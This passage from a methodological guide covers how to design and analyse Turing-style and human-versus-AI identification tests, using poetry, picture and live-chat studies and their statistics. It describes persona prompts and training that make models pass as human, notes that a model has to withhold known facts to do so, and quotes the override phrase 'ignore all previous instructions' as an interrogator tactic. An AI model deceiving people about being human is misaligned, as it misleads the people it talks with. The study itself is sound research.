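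More than one of these explanations may be true, and the first two could reinforce each other. Chen and colleagues propose an experiment to separate those two, based on an older finding that a good mood makes people more satisfied with their lives unless somebody points out what caused the mood. Researchers would change how much people enjoy a work without changing the work, then remind some of them where the extra pleasure came from. If people treat pleasure as evidence of a human maker, the reminder should weaken the link between enjoying the work and believing a person made it. If that belief produces the pleasure, the reminder should make little difference. Another group would need an irrelevant reminder, in case any interruption changes how people look at the work.

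That experiment would not settle the other two explanations. To remove the pressure for consistency, researchers could ask one group only about quality and another only about origin. To test for a shared cause, they could vary something specific, such as how easy a poem is to understand, and see whether both answers change.

### Why the two answers are not independent evidence

Whichever explanation is right, judges may call a work human partly because they like it. When judges prefer a machine's poems and also take them for human work, the second result may largely follow from the first, so it may not be a separate success.

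The poetry figures give a rough idea of how much this matters. ChatGPT's poems scored 1.12 points higher on quality than the human poems. At 11.5 percentage points more "human" verdicts per rating point, that lead alone would make readers judge them human about 13 percentage points more often. Readers actually judged 61% of ChatGPT's poems and 55% of the human poems to be human, a difference of 6 percentage points. By this estimate, if the two sets had scored equally on quality, readers would have judged ChatGPT's poems human about 7 percentage points less often than the human poems. Readers may have noticed something machine-like in ChatGPT's poems but enjoyed them enough to judge them human anyway.

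This calculation is rough because the 11.5-point slope comes from comparing different readers of the same poem, and it may not apply to differences between poems. But Porter and Machery also found that the ratings accounted for readers' tendency to judge the AI poems human. An organiser who wants to claim that AI works resemble human ones should therefore check whether people can tell them apart when they like both equally.

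A machine can also fail the test because judges think its work is poor. They may call a dull poem AI because it is dull, and they would do the same to a dull poem by a human. When judges call a work machine-made, the organiser should check whether they had already rated it poorly.

### Blind or labelled

A test of quality should hide who made the works and preferably not mention AI at all. In *Reading without knowing* (2026), readers rated human and AI translations of literary excerpts about equally, but some reconsidered their judgments when the researchers prompted them to consider that AI might have been involved. Porter and Machery's unlabelled group received a similar prompt before reading anything, because the consent page said the study was about perceptions of authorship in poetry.

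*On Acid Drops and Teardrops*, by Colton, Cook and colleagues, argues that researchers have made the bias against work made by software worse by running Turing-style comparisons. This is a good reason to keep identification questions out of a quality test, but a weaker objection to identification tests, which have to ask about the maker.

True labels are appropriate when the claim is about how people will receive work openly sold as AI-made. A publisher who must disclose AI use learns little from a blind test about how readers will react to the disclosure. The labels should use the wording that buyers will see.

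False labels are useful mainly for measuring the bias itself. The organiser should give both labels the same form, rather than naming a celebrated author in one and a product in the other, and should tell participants the truth afterwards. Each judge should see only one kind of labelling, as in the experiment on *Exercises in Style*, because a judge who sees the same work under two labels will guess what the study is about.

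### Which question first

If the same people must both rate the works and identify the machine's, they should rate all the works before anyone asks them which are the machine's. Porter and Machery's readers did both for one poem before moving on to the next, so after the first poem they rated each one knowing that a question about AI would follow.

Asking for ratings first keeps the identification question from influencing them, but the ratings can still influence the guesses. Giving the two questions to separate groups is safest, though it takes more judges and prevents the organiser from checking whether each person's guesses follow their ratings. A study with enough money could add a smaller third group that answers both.

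An easier check is to reverse the order for half the subjects, as Noll did in 1966. If the two halves give different results, the organiser has found an order effect, but the two answers may still be linked even when the results match, as Chamberlain's experiment illustrates.

### Whether judges know how many works are the machine's

Judges in an identification test who aren't told what proportion of the works are machine-made will assume one. A judge who thinks machine works are rare will answer "human" most of the time. If judges can't tell the works apart at all and answer "human" for about 80% of them, the machine's 80% pass rate is less impressive than it sounds, because the human works pass equally often.

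The actual proportion of machine-made works also affects the score. If half the works are machine-made, these judges get 50% right. If only a fifth are, they get 68% right without any skill, because they are correct about 80% of the human works and 20% of the machine-made ones.

Telling judges the exact number of machine texts lets them work out some answers by elimination, as when they know that five of ten poems are the machine's. If they know that one of two stories is the machine's, their first answer determines the second, which adds no information. Sears and Weisberg gave each person two stories in their guessing experiments, and Il Foglio reports that 39% of answers were correct in one experiment and 52% in the other. Anyone interpreting such figures needs to know what the readers knew about the mix of human and machine stories.

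A simple solution is to decide by coin toss whether each work is a human's or a machine's, and to tell the judges so. They then know that each work has an even chance of being the machine's, but cannot deduce one answer from another. The proportion of machine works will vary between judges, so the organiser should report results for human and machine works separately.

### Whether to ask for reasons

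The reasons judges give can help an organiser tell a fault from a difference in style, but they are an incomplete record of how people decide. In Alexander's test, people who said they mainly looked for small errors, such as badly drawn hands, were 23.4 points more likely to call a picture human when it was their favourite. The figure was 23.8 points for people who said they judged good or creative art to be human. The two groups described different methods, but their judgments followed their liking about equally closely.

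Optional reasons also come from a self-selected group of judges. In Porter and Machery's identification experiment, only 950 of the 1,634 participants gave any. Requiring a reason for every work would fill the gaps, but it would tire judges and might push them towards features that are easy to put into words. A reasonable compromise is to require reasons for a few randomly chosen works, and to ask for them only after the judge has given a final answer.

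## Run a live conversation test

Researchers call the judge in a live conversation test the interrogator, and the human and the machine the witnesses. Two recent studies tested language models using Turing's paired version, which has one human witness and one machine witness. The best models passed in one study, but interrogators in the other identified the machine almost every time.

### Jones and Bergen's three-party test

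Jones and Bergen (2026) reported the pass in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, first released as a preprint in 2025. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego, then repeated the test with 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness.

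The interrogator saw both conversations side by side, sent the first message in each, and had up to five minutes. No message could exceed 300 characters. The software delayed the machine's replies according to the length of the messages, so instant answers would not give it away. A typical conversation contained only eight messages, about four from each side.

The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and ELIZA, Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist from the 1960s. ELIZA was there to check that the interrogators were trying. If they could not recognise even ELIZA, a score near 50% against the other machines might only reflect a lack of effort.

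The language models received one of two sets of instructions. The basic version told the model it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. It also supplied the rules, recent news and facts that the human witnesses would know, such as the current psychology courses. The persona version also told the model to play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona after trying five prompts on seven models.

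The table gives the share of games in which interrogators chose the machine as the human.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | 254 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 247 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, basic | 26% | 47% | 38% | 123 |
| GPT-4.5, basic | 28% | 42% | 36% | 141 |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 133 |
| GPT-4o, basic | 17% | 25% | 21% | 125 |

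In both groups, interrogators judged GPT-4.5 with the persona to be the human more often than they chose the actual human witness. Interrogators who saw no difference would have split evenly, so this is not quite indistinguishability. They did recognise ELIZA, so they could spot a weak machine.

The fair comparison for GPT-4o's 21% is the 36% that GPT-4.5 scored without the persona, because GPT-4o never received the persona in this test. News reports often compare it with GPT-4.5's 73% instead, which makes the newer model look far more convincing. In an earlier test that Jones and Bergen cite, people who talked to a single witness judged GPT-4o with a persona to be human 77% of the time. That format is easier for a machine because there is no real person to compare it with, but the result suggests that GPT-4o's low score here depended a lot on its instructions.

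### What the interrogators asked

Interrogators mostly chatted. In 61% of games they made small talk about the witness's day, job or other personal details, and in 50% they asked about things like opinions, emotions and experiences. In 19% they simply asked whether the witness was human. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing had imagined.

Interrogators did best when they typed something strange, such as random letters or nonsense words, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to override a model's instructions ("ignore all previous instructions"). Few interrogators did either, and Jones and Bergen cannot tell whether these tactics helped or whether better interrogators happened to use them. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. Models are trained on many descriptions of experiences such as being in love,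 so they can easily write similar ones.

Interrogators most often explained their verdicts by citing the witness's language (27%) or the flow of the conversation (23%). They tended to be more accurate when they relied on how directly the witness handled questions, or on something the witness didn't know. A witness who can't supply a fact that any AI could supply is probably a person. A modern model therefore has to withhold some facts to pass, much as Turing expected a machine to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic.

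ELIZA's wins also show how much people's judgments depend on what they expect of a machine. Many of the interrogators who chose it as the human thought it was too unhelpful to be an AI. One wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude". People used to polite chatbots may take a crude program's unhelpfulness as a sign that it is human, which nobody would have done in 1966.

The undergraduates did better than the Prolific group with all but one type of question. They asked more about logic and mathematics, and could test whether a witness knew the campus. People who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were no better at finding the human. Russell's panel had a near-perfect record on AI articles, but its five judges had shown their skill beforehand and had whole articles to read. A few short messages full of slang contain little of the formal vocabulary the panel looked for.

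### The same model with and without a persona

Adding the persona raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73% and Llama's from 38% to 56%. The underlying models and the groups of interrogators were the same, so the test measures presentation as well as ability. An organiser who had used only the basic instructions would have reported that GPT-4.5 failed.

With the basic instructions, neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o did significantly better than ELIZA in either group. GPT-4.5 can write a program or explain a proof, while ELIZA rearranges the user's words, so a test that cannot separate the two is a poor measure of ability.

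Jones and Bergen argue that the persona does not undermine the pass. They point out that every program needs instructions, and that ELIZA's replies come from rules a human wrote. A developer could also train the same behaviour into a model so it needed no prompt. These are good reasons to accept a resemblance claim about GPT-4.5 with this persona. But the claim must name both the model and the persona, because it is false of GPT-4.5 with the basic instructions.

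Jones and Bergen also argue that tricks of style cannot explain the whole result. A machine might lose because of its style, but to win it must seem more human than the real person in the other window. They are partly right, because the persona would not help a program that could not follow a conversation, and keeping up a character through unpredictable questions is a real ability. But once a model can do that, the size of its lead may depend mostly on how well its character fits the interrogators' idea of a human. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness as interrogators imagine it, and they suggest that human witnesses who also played an introverted 19-year-old might have matched GPT-4.5.

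In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's news story about the study, Bergen draws the narrower conclusion that the models can seem human but are not as good at working out how to do so. With only the basic instructions, they had to work this out themselves and mostly failed. The persona gave them a solution that people had already worked out.

### Training a model to seem human

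Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026), in *HAL*, trained humanlike presentation into a model directly. They took 557 games from Jones and Bergen's transcripts, leaving out those with very short conversations, and had GPT-5 guess which witness was human and give its reasons. They condensed the reasons into 32 traits and kept the 16 that best separated the human witnesses from the machines. GPT-5 then rated how far each trait applied to a conversation, from 1 to 5, and a formula turned the ratings into a single score:

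humanlikeness = *w*<sub>1</sub>*a*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*a*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>16</sub>*a*<sub>16</sub> + *b*.

Here each *a* is the rating for one trait, each *w* is the weight Hasan and colleagues found for that trait by fitting the formula to the transcripts, and *b* is a constant. Brief, casual replies had the largest weight (1.37), followed by small typos and uneven punctuation (0.71) and typing in lower case (0.47). Slang had a slightly negative weight, perhaps because the machines' persona instructions included using it. The formula describes what separated people from machines in these games, not human conversation in general.

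Hasan and colleagues then generated thousands of conversations, scored them and trained several models to write more like the higher-scoring ones. To test one of these models, a version of the open model Qwen2.5-14B, they asked 69 people to act as a doctor and talk to two chatbots, both playing the same patient. The participants said which seemed more human and how sure they were.

| Model | Score for seeming human | Score on EQBench3, a test of emotional intelligence |
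|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B after training | 61.8% | 52.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B before training | 53.6% | 54.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 34.3% | 61.4 |

The training made the model seem more human but hardly changed its emotional intelligence, as far as this test and a second one could measure. GPT-4o-mini did best of the three models on both tests, yet participants found it the least human. All the patients were machines, so 61.8% doesn't measure how often a model passes as a person, and the eight-point improvement is modest. Still, the result agrees with the persona comparison. A developer can raise a model's score for seeming human without making it more capable, at least in the ways that Hasan and colleagues measured.

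### A closer copy of Turing's rules

Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues reported the failure in *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (2025). They objected that earlier studies had imposed a time limit and left out the game in which a man pretends to be a woman, which Turing used as the standard for the machine.

They ran 37 games of each kind at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, with no time limit. Interrogators identified a man imitating a woman in 16 games (43%), which is consistent with guessing. They identified GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, in 36 games (97%). GPT-4 Turbo clearly failed by Turing's own standard, because it deceived interrogators far less often than the man did.

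Temtsin and colleagues attribute the difference from earlier results to the lack of a time limit. Games with the machine lasted 14 minutes on average, and only four of the 74 games ended within five minutes. Longer games were no more likely to end in a correct answer, but this is weak evidence against their explanation because interrogators who found the task easy could stop early. Jones and Bergen provide a better check in a further study with 205 people from Prolific, in which every game lasted exactly 15 minutes and each conversation typically contained 22 messages. Interrogators chose GPT-5, which replaced the discontinued GPT-4.5, as the human in 59% of games, Llama in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. Both language models used the persona and passed.

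Llama's score was nine points lower than in the five-minute test with the Prolific group, so the extra time may have helped interrogators a little, though a drop of that size could be due to chance. GPT-5's score cannot be compared with GPT-4.5's in the same way, because both the model and the test length changed.

The instructions are a more likely explanation for GPT-4 Turbo's failure. Temtsin and colleagues told it to be a student at the university and to make frequent grammatical errors, but also to use "formal language" and seldom ask a question back. That formality is nearly the opposite of the casual manner that helped the models in San Diego. The two studies also disagree less than their headlines suggest, because both found that interrogators usually catch a capable model that has no effective persona. Jones and Bergen's undergraduates correctly picked the human over GPT-4o 83% of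 the time when the model had only the basic instructions. Neither study tested GPT-4 Turbo with Jones and Bergen's persona, which would have shown how much the instructions mattered.

### Whether five minutes is too easy

Many readers of Jones and Bergen's preprint felt that a short chat with a casual interrogator was a weak version of the test. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *Large language models pass the Turing test*, one commenter described using the researchers' public website and identifying the human with two questions. The first was "Hi, how many words are there in this sentence?" One witness answered eight and, when challenged, claimed to have recounted and said eight again. The other correctly said nine and seemed puzzled to be asked.

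Another commenter replied that five minutes and an "average interrogator" are Turing's own terms. Both are in his 1950 paper, where he predicted that in about fifty years such an interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes of questioning.

But this was a forecast of progress, not the standard for passing. In 1952, as Temtsin and colleagues note, Turing said it would be at least 100 years before a machine passed, so he evidently saw the two as different. The organisers of a 2014 event at the University of Reading nevertheless used the 70% figure to announce that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed. It also had a persona, a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave judges a reason to excuse its poor conversation.

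The 70% figure is also a low standard, because a machine meets it if interrogators choose it as the human in at least 30% of games. GPT-4.5 and Llama did so overall even with the basic instructions, and ELIZA came within three points of 30% among the Prolific group.

The reply establishes that Jones and Bergen ran a recognisable Turing test, and that their result holds for brief chats with ordinary people. Someone worried about fake accounts on a dating site needs that information. But the result doesn't establish general ability, because Shieber's argument requires long, free questioning by people who know how to probe.

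An easy format does not guarantee a pass either. Temtsin and colleagues excluded computer science and philosophy students from the games with GPT-4 Turbo, because Turing had said that interrogators should not be experts on machines. The interrogators still identified GPT-4 Turbo as the machine 36 times out of 37.

### Harder versions

The Metaculus forecasting question *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) sets a much stricter test. The conversation must last at least two hours, and the judges and human witnesses must all have an expert understanding of AI and its failures. Jones and Bergen leave expert interrogators and sessions of an hour or more to future work. Their 15-minute games with GPT-5 fall far short of this standard, and GPT-5 is no longer among the strongest models.

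Another way to make the test harder is to have the machine imitate someone the interrogator knows. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system that imitates one member of their team, using ten years of that person's messages. Friends and colleagues chatted with two anonymous partners for up to ten minutes and chose which one was the real person. They chose correctly in 13 of the 20 rounds that paired the real person with the system. When the system was paired with a friend imitating that person, they chose the system in 7 of 10 rounds.

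Neither result differs significantly from guessing, but with so few rounds that proves little. If interrogators could identify their friend 65% of the time, a test with 20 rounds would usually fail to detect it. The rules also made impersonators harder to identify. A friend who could ask about last year's birthday present would find most of them quickly, but the two partners had to discuss a set problem, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and in the human version the researchers disqualified anyone who asked unrelated personal questions.

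### What to fix before the first conversation

The organiser should choose a conversation length that suits the claim being tested. Five minutes is reasonable for a claim about brief encounters online. For broader claims, Temtsin and colleagues recommend 14 to 23 minutes if the pass mark is 50%, and 24 to 34 if the organiser also runs the game with a man and a woman. The shorter range comes from games against a machine that people found easy to recognise, so a test of a more convincing model probably needs the longer range. If interrogators may stop early, the organiser should report how long they talked.

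Interrogators and human witnesses both need a reason to try. A bored witness who answers "idk" to every question makes the machine seem more human by comparison. In the human version of their game, Wellyanto and colleagues paid the interrogator and the real person $5 each for a correct identification and paid the impersonator $10 for a wrong one. Jones and Bergen did not reward accuracy, so their results may understate how well interrogators can do.

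Experience with chatbots did not predict success in San Diego, so recruiting people who say they use AI a lot is not enough. To support a claim about skilled interrogators, the organiser should screen candidates as for any other test, with practice rounds in which they learn whether they were right. AI models are not yet a dependable substitute for human interrogators. GPT-5 picked the human in 65% of the transcripts that Hasan and colleagues used, compared with 55% for the original interrogators, but several other models did worse than chance. *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) reports an experiment in which seven chatbots identified only three AI participants in 98 tests.

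Each question the rules forbid narrows the claim that the test can support. Organisers may have good reason to forbid requests for a witness's name or address, but they should allow jailbreaks, nonsense and counting puzzles, which are among the interrogator's best ways to tell a machine from a person. If the rules exclude these, organisers should say so beside the score. Publishing the full transcripts, as Jones and Bergen did, lets readers check how hard the interrogators pressed.

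The two witnesses also need comparable instructions. In Turing's game, the human witness tries to help the interrogator, probably by telling the truth, while the machine tries to deceive. Both should have the same background facts, such as the date and the weather, so that the machine does not fail merely for lacking them. The organiser should publish the machine's full prompt and test the same model with a plain prompt. Having some human witnesses play the machine's persona would also be useful. If those witnesses then win about half their games against the machine, its earlier lead came from the persona it was given.

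## Count the answers

In most identification tests, the organiser compares the percentage of correct answers with the 50% expected from guessing. A score near 50% is a pass only if enough judges saw enough works. A score far below 50% is good evidence that the judges could see a difference.

### Scores well below 50%

In Noll's experiment, 28 of 100 people correctly identified the computer's picture. If everyone had guessed at random, a score at least that far from 50 would turn up about once in 80,000 experiments. His subjects evidently saw a difference, but most of them took the computer's disorderly picture for a person's work.

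GPT-4.5's 73% win rate with the persona is a similar case, since interrogators picked the real human only 27% of the time. Jones and Bergen concede that, in one sense, a model so different from people has failed a test of indistinguishability. They reply that people also differ from one another, so if two humans competed as witnesses, one might win most of the games by being more convincing. That is a fair defence of the claim that GPT-4.5 seemed human, but interrogators who were only guessing would hardly ever pick the real human in as few as 27% of 254 games.

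*Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) shows how a judge can respond to a useful clue but draw the wrong conclusion from it. Each judge read a short story about something like a lie or a misunderstanding, then two correct answers to a question about it, one by a person and one by an AI model. Some judges had to pick the AI's answer and others the human's. In one part of the study, GPT-4 was both the writer and the judge, and its answers were longer than people's. It tended to pick the longer answer whether it was asked to find the AI's or the human's. It beat chance when looking for the AI's answer and did much worse than chance when looking for the human's.

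### Sensitivity and bias

The percentage of correct answers doesn't separate judges' ability to tell works apart from their general readiness to answer "human". Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, gives each its own number. Suppose judges see one work at a time. Let *H* be the share of human works they call human, and *F* the share of machine works they call human. Then

sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

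bias: *c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2.

The function *z*, which spreadsheets can calculate, turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Sensitivity, usually called "d prime", is zero if judges can't tell the works apart and negative if they tend to mistake each kind for the other. A negative *c* means that judges lean towards answering "human".

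In Porter and Machery's second poetry experiment, readers who saw no labels judged 55% of the human poems and 61% of ChatGPT's to be human. Since *z*(55%) is 0.13 and *z*(61%) is 0.28, *d′* is −0.15 and *c* is −0.20. The negative *c* means that readers leaned towards answering "human" for both kinds of poem, so the 61% partly reflects that bias. The small negative *d′* means that they could barely tell the two kinds apart and were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT's poems human.

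A forced choice between two works needs a different formula, because a judge who can compare them has more to go on:

*d′* = √2 × *z*(share correct).

Unbiased judges with a *d′* of 1 get 69% right when they see works singly and 76% right when they see them in pairs. Judges who score 60% on pairs are therefore worse at telling the works apart than judges who score 60% on single works. In a forced choice, judges may favour the first or the second work, so organisers should alternate the positions, as Noll did with his labels.

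| Test | Format | Result | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noll's pictures | Pair | 28% correct | −0.82 |
| GPT-4.5 with persona (Jones and Bergen) | Pair | 27% correct | −0.86 |
| Porter and Machery's poems, second experiment | Single | 55% of human and 61% of AI poems called human | −0.15 |
| Alexander's pictures | Single | 63% of human and 42% of AI pictures called human | 0.53 |

Zhao and colleagues measured *d′* for 3,824 people, who each made one choice. They left out the adjustment for pairs, so their figures can be compared with one another but not with those in the table. When people had to pick the AI's answer, their *d′* was 1.36 against GPT-4 and 0.77 against GPT-5. When they had to pick the human's, it was 1.10 and 0.27. The wording made a large difference, even though identifying one of two answers also identifies the other, so organisers should report which question they asked.

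To see whether people were missing clues, Zhao and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to 12 features of the answers, such as length, punctuation and typing errors. It separated GPT-4's answers from people's with 98.3% accuracy and GPT-5's with 92.5%. GPT-5's answers were therefore a little more like people's, but plenty of clues remained. Human judges still paid attention to length, which no longer distinguished GPT-5's answers from people's, and made little use of punctuation and typos. People who often used chatbots were better at picking out GPT-5's answer, but not at picking out the human's.

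An average near 50% can also hide a few judges who can tell. Calculating *d′* for each person can help find them, and *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) does this for people working with human and AI teammates. Suppose 100 people judge 12 works each, and ten of them are always right while the other 90 guess. The group scores about 55%, as it would if everyone did slightly better than chance. But only one guesser in 4,096 gets all 12 right, so ten perfect scores would clearly not be luck. When results are less extreme, the organiser should retest the best judges on new works, because some people in any large group will do well by luck.

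### Failing to find a difference

Suppose judges get 54 answers right out of 100. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true scores compatible with this result, runs from 44% to 64%. Judges who would be right 60% of the time in a longer test could easily get this score. But it isn't significantly different from 50%, so many organisers would report that people could not tell the works apart. Counting a non-significant result as a pass would make tests with fewer people easier to pass, because they are less likely to detect a real difference.

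Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, call this one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature. They recommend an equivalence test, which asks whether any difference is too small to matter. For an identification test it has three steps:

1. Before collecting answers, choose a margin, such as 5 points either side of 50%.
2. Calculate the 90% confidence interval for the score *p* from *n* judgments, which is approximately *p* ± 1.645 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).
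3. Claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies inside the margin, here between 45% and 55%.

The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. One can rule out a true score of 55% or more, and the other a true score of 45% or less.

The number of judgments needed depends mainly on the margin. If judges really are guessing, and the organiser wants an 80% chance of being able to show it, the formula is

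*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)<sup>2</sup> × 0.25 / margin<sup>2</sup>.

| Margin | Range allowed | Independent judgments needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 40% to 60% | about 215 |
| 5 points | 45% to 55% | about 860 |
| 3 points | 47% to 53% | about 2,380 |
| 2 points | 48% to 52% | about 5,350 |

With a 5-point margin and fewer than 271 judgments, even a score of exactly 50% can't pass, because the interval is too wide. If the true score is 52%, the organiser needs about 1,700 judgments. These figures assume the judgments are independent. Ten answers from one person usually provide less information than ten answers from ten people, so a test that collects many answers from each judge needs more answers in total.

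#### A published equivalence test, rechecked

*BEAGLE* (2026) describes an AI system that simulates students learning to program. Its developers showed 71 people replays of code being written and asked whether each came from a real student or an AI. Participants got 450 of 852 answers right, or 52.8%. To their credit, the developers ran an equivalence test, with the margin set at a *d′* of 0.3. They found a *d′* of 0.15 and concluded that the simulated students were perceptually equivalent to real ones.

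For unbiased judges looking at single works, a *d′* of 0.3 means 56% correct, so the margin was about 6 points. The 90% interval for the score runs from 50.0% to 55.6%, which fits between 44% and 56%, but the result would have been inconclusive with a 5-point margin. The calculation treats all 852 answers as independent, although each person gave about 12. If some people were better at the task than others, the real interval is wider and may not fit the 6-point margin either.

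#### Choosing the margin

The mathematics does not determine whether 5 points or 6 is the right margin. Tomek and colleagues advise choosing the smallest difference that would matter in practice and explaining the choice. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) provides a spreadsheet and software for planning such tests. Organisers can also commit in advance to how they will interpret the results. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), a study of the effects of shrinking AI models, registered a promise not to interpret "failure to reject a difference as equivalence".

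With enough data, a result can be both significantly different from 50% and equivalent to it within the margin. Porter and Machery's first experiment collected 16,340 judgments, of which 46.6% were correct. If we treat the judgments as independent, the 90% interval is 46.0% to 47.2%. Readers mislabeled those hundred poems slightly more often than not, but their accuracy was within 5 points of 50%.

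Some claims require a limit on scores in only one direction. A company that wants to show that people can't catch its chatbot, for example, has to rule out scores above 55% but not scores below 45%. In Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games against Llama with the persona, interrogators were right 67 times out of 151, and the 90% interval ends at 51%, which rules out 55%. In the undergraduates' five-minute games against the same system, they were right 59 times out of 108, and the interval extends to about 62%, so it doesn't rule out 55%. Jones and Bergen counted both as passes because neither score was significantly above chance, but only the first is good evidence that interrogators could not find the human.

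The games against ELIZA show that the test could detect a large difference, but it could still have missed a smaller one in 108 games.

Organisers who let judges answer "no difference" have to decide how to count those answers. *TextSeal* (2026) presents a hidden watermark for AI text and had people compare marked and unmarked versions. It used a 5-point margin and counted ties as evidence that people could not see the mark. That is reasonable if people were looking for a difference, but if they were only saying which text they preferred, a tie could also mean that they noticed a difference and didn't mind it.

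### When many judges vote

A 5-point advantage sounds negligible, but it can be enough for a crowd. Suppose each judge is right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least three out of five are right is

10 × 0.6<sup>3</sup> × 0.4<sup>2</sup> + 5 × 0.6<sup>4</sup> × 0.4 + 0.6<sup>5</sup> = 68%.

| Judges | Majority right if each is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each is right 40% of the time |
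|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

If each judge is right only 55% of the time, a majority of 101 judges will be right about 84% of the time. So when an organiser reports that judges "barely beat chance", a large group may still be able to identify the works fairly reliably. Russell's panel benefited from pooling their answers because the judges relied on different clues.

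Pooling judgments works only if judges make different mistakes. When they share a wrong idea, adding more judges makes the majority more reliably wrong, as the right-hand column shows. A committee drawn from Noll's typists and engineers would nearly always have picked the Mondrian as the computer's work.

An average above 50% doesn't remove the danger, because a clue may help people judge some works and mislead them on others. Suppose 90% of judges are right about each work in one half of the set, and 30% are right about each work in the other half. The average judge scores 60%. A large crowd that decides each work by majority vote gets the first half right and the second half wrong, so it scores 50%, less than its average member.

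Most people recognised *Ancient Gate*, one of Alexander's pictures, as AI, but they took another, *Paris Scene*, for human work. Adding ten thousand similar voters would not have corrected the mistake about *Paris Scene*. Organisers should report how many works the majority got right as well as the average judge's score.

### Works are a sample too

In Porter and Machery's second experiment, 230 readers made 2,300 judgments, of which 47.3% were correct. If we consider only the number of judgments, the margin of error is about 2 points, so the score is significantly below 50%. But all the readers saw the same ten poems. A different ten might have given quite a different score, and recruiting more readers would not reveal this.

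Most researchers would distrust a brain-scanning study that compared five people with five others, but *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* points out that many make essentially the same mistake with the pictures or words they show. The psychologist Herbert Clark described the problem in 1973 with a thought experiment that *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells and applies to claims about GPT-4. Two experimenters want to know whether people respond differently to nouns and verbs. Each picks some nouns and verbs at random and tests many people. They get opposite results, both statistically significant, because each has measured the peculiarities of their own word list.

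A rough formula shows how much the number of works matters. If scores vary between works with a standard deviation *s*, and the test has *m* works and *n* judgments, the standard error of the overall score is about

√(*s*<sup>2</sup>/*m* + 0.25/*n*).

More judges reduce only the second part. Suppose *s* is 20 points, which is plausible given the gap between *Ancient Gate* and *Paris Scene*. With ten works, the 95% margin of error is 12.6 points for 2,300 judgments and would still be 12.4 for unlimited judgments.

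| Works | Margin of error with unlimited judgments |
|---|---|
| 10 | 12.4 points |
| 50 | 5.5 points |
| 100 | 3.9 points |
| 400 | 2.0 points |

An equivalence test has the same limitation. With this much variation, an organiser who wants to show that judges are within 5 points of chance on poems in general needs about 137 poems, even with unlimited readers. The 860 judgments calculated earlier are enough only for a claim about the works in the test.

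Allowing for the sample of works doesn't always overturn a result. Chen and colleagues found a 22.1-point link between favourites and "human" verdicts, with a 95% interval of 21.3 to 22.9 points when they treated only the people as a sample. When they treated the 50 pictures as a sample too, the interval was about three times as wide, at 19.6 to 24.6 points, but still well above zero.

The usual solution is a mixed-effects model, which estimates how much people differ and how much works differ, and allows for both. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) argued for treating works this way and noted that researchers seldom accounted for the sampling of stimuli. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing whether people notice alterations to images, fits such a model before running the equivalence test. An organiser without a statistician can get a rough answer by calculating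 a score for each work and analysing those scores instead of the individual judgments.

### An exercise: Noll's figures

Noll published enough detail for readers to check his statistics, and two of his results need correcting.

Noll reported that the 59% preference for the computer's picture differed from chance at the 5% level. If people have no preference, the probability that 59 or more out of 100 will choose the computer's picture is 4.4%. The probability that 59 or more will choose the same picture, whichever it is, is 8.9%. The result is therefore significant only in a one-sided test, which would be appropriate if Noll had predicted beforehand that people would prefer the computer's picture. His paper mentions no such prediction. The 95% interval runs from 49% to 69%, which includes an even split. The identification result is significant in either test.

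The other correction concerns the difference between technical and non-technical staff. Noll tested it with chi-square, a measure of how far a table of counts departs from what we would expect if the two things were unrelated. He reported a value of 149.798. For a table with two rows and two columns, chi-square can't exceed the number of people, which was 100. His percentages give these counts:

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
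|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 24 | 45 | 69 |
| Non-technical | 4 | 27 | 31 |
| Total | 28 | 72 | 100 |

The formula multiplies the number of people by the squared difference between the diagonal products, then divides by the four totals:

100 × (24 × 27 − 45 × 4)<sup>2</sup> / (69 × 31 × 28 × 72) = 5.1.

Noll also used Yates's correction, a standard adjustment for small tables, which lowers the value to 4.1. The same method reproduces his figure of 5.452 for the link between liking abstract art and preferring the computer's picture, so 149.798 looks like an error rather than the result of a different kind of test.

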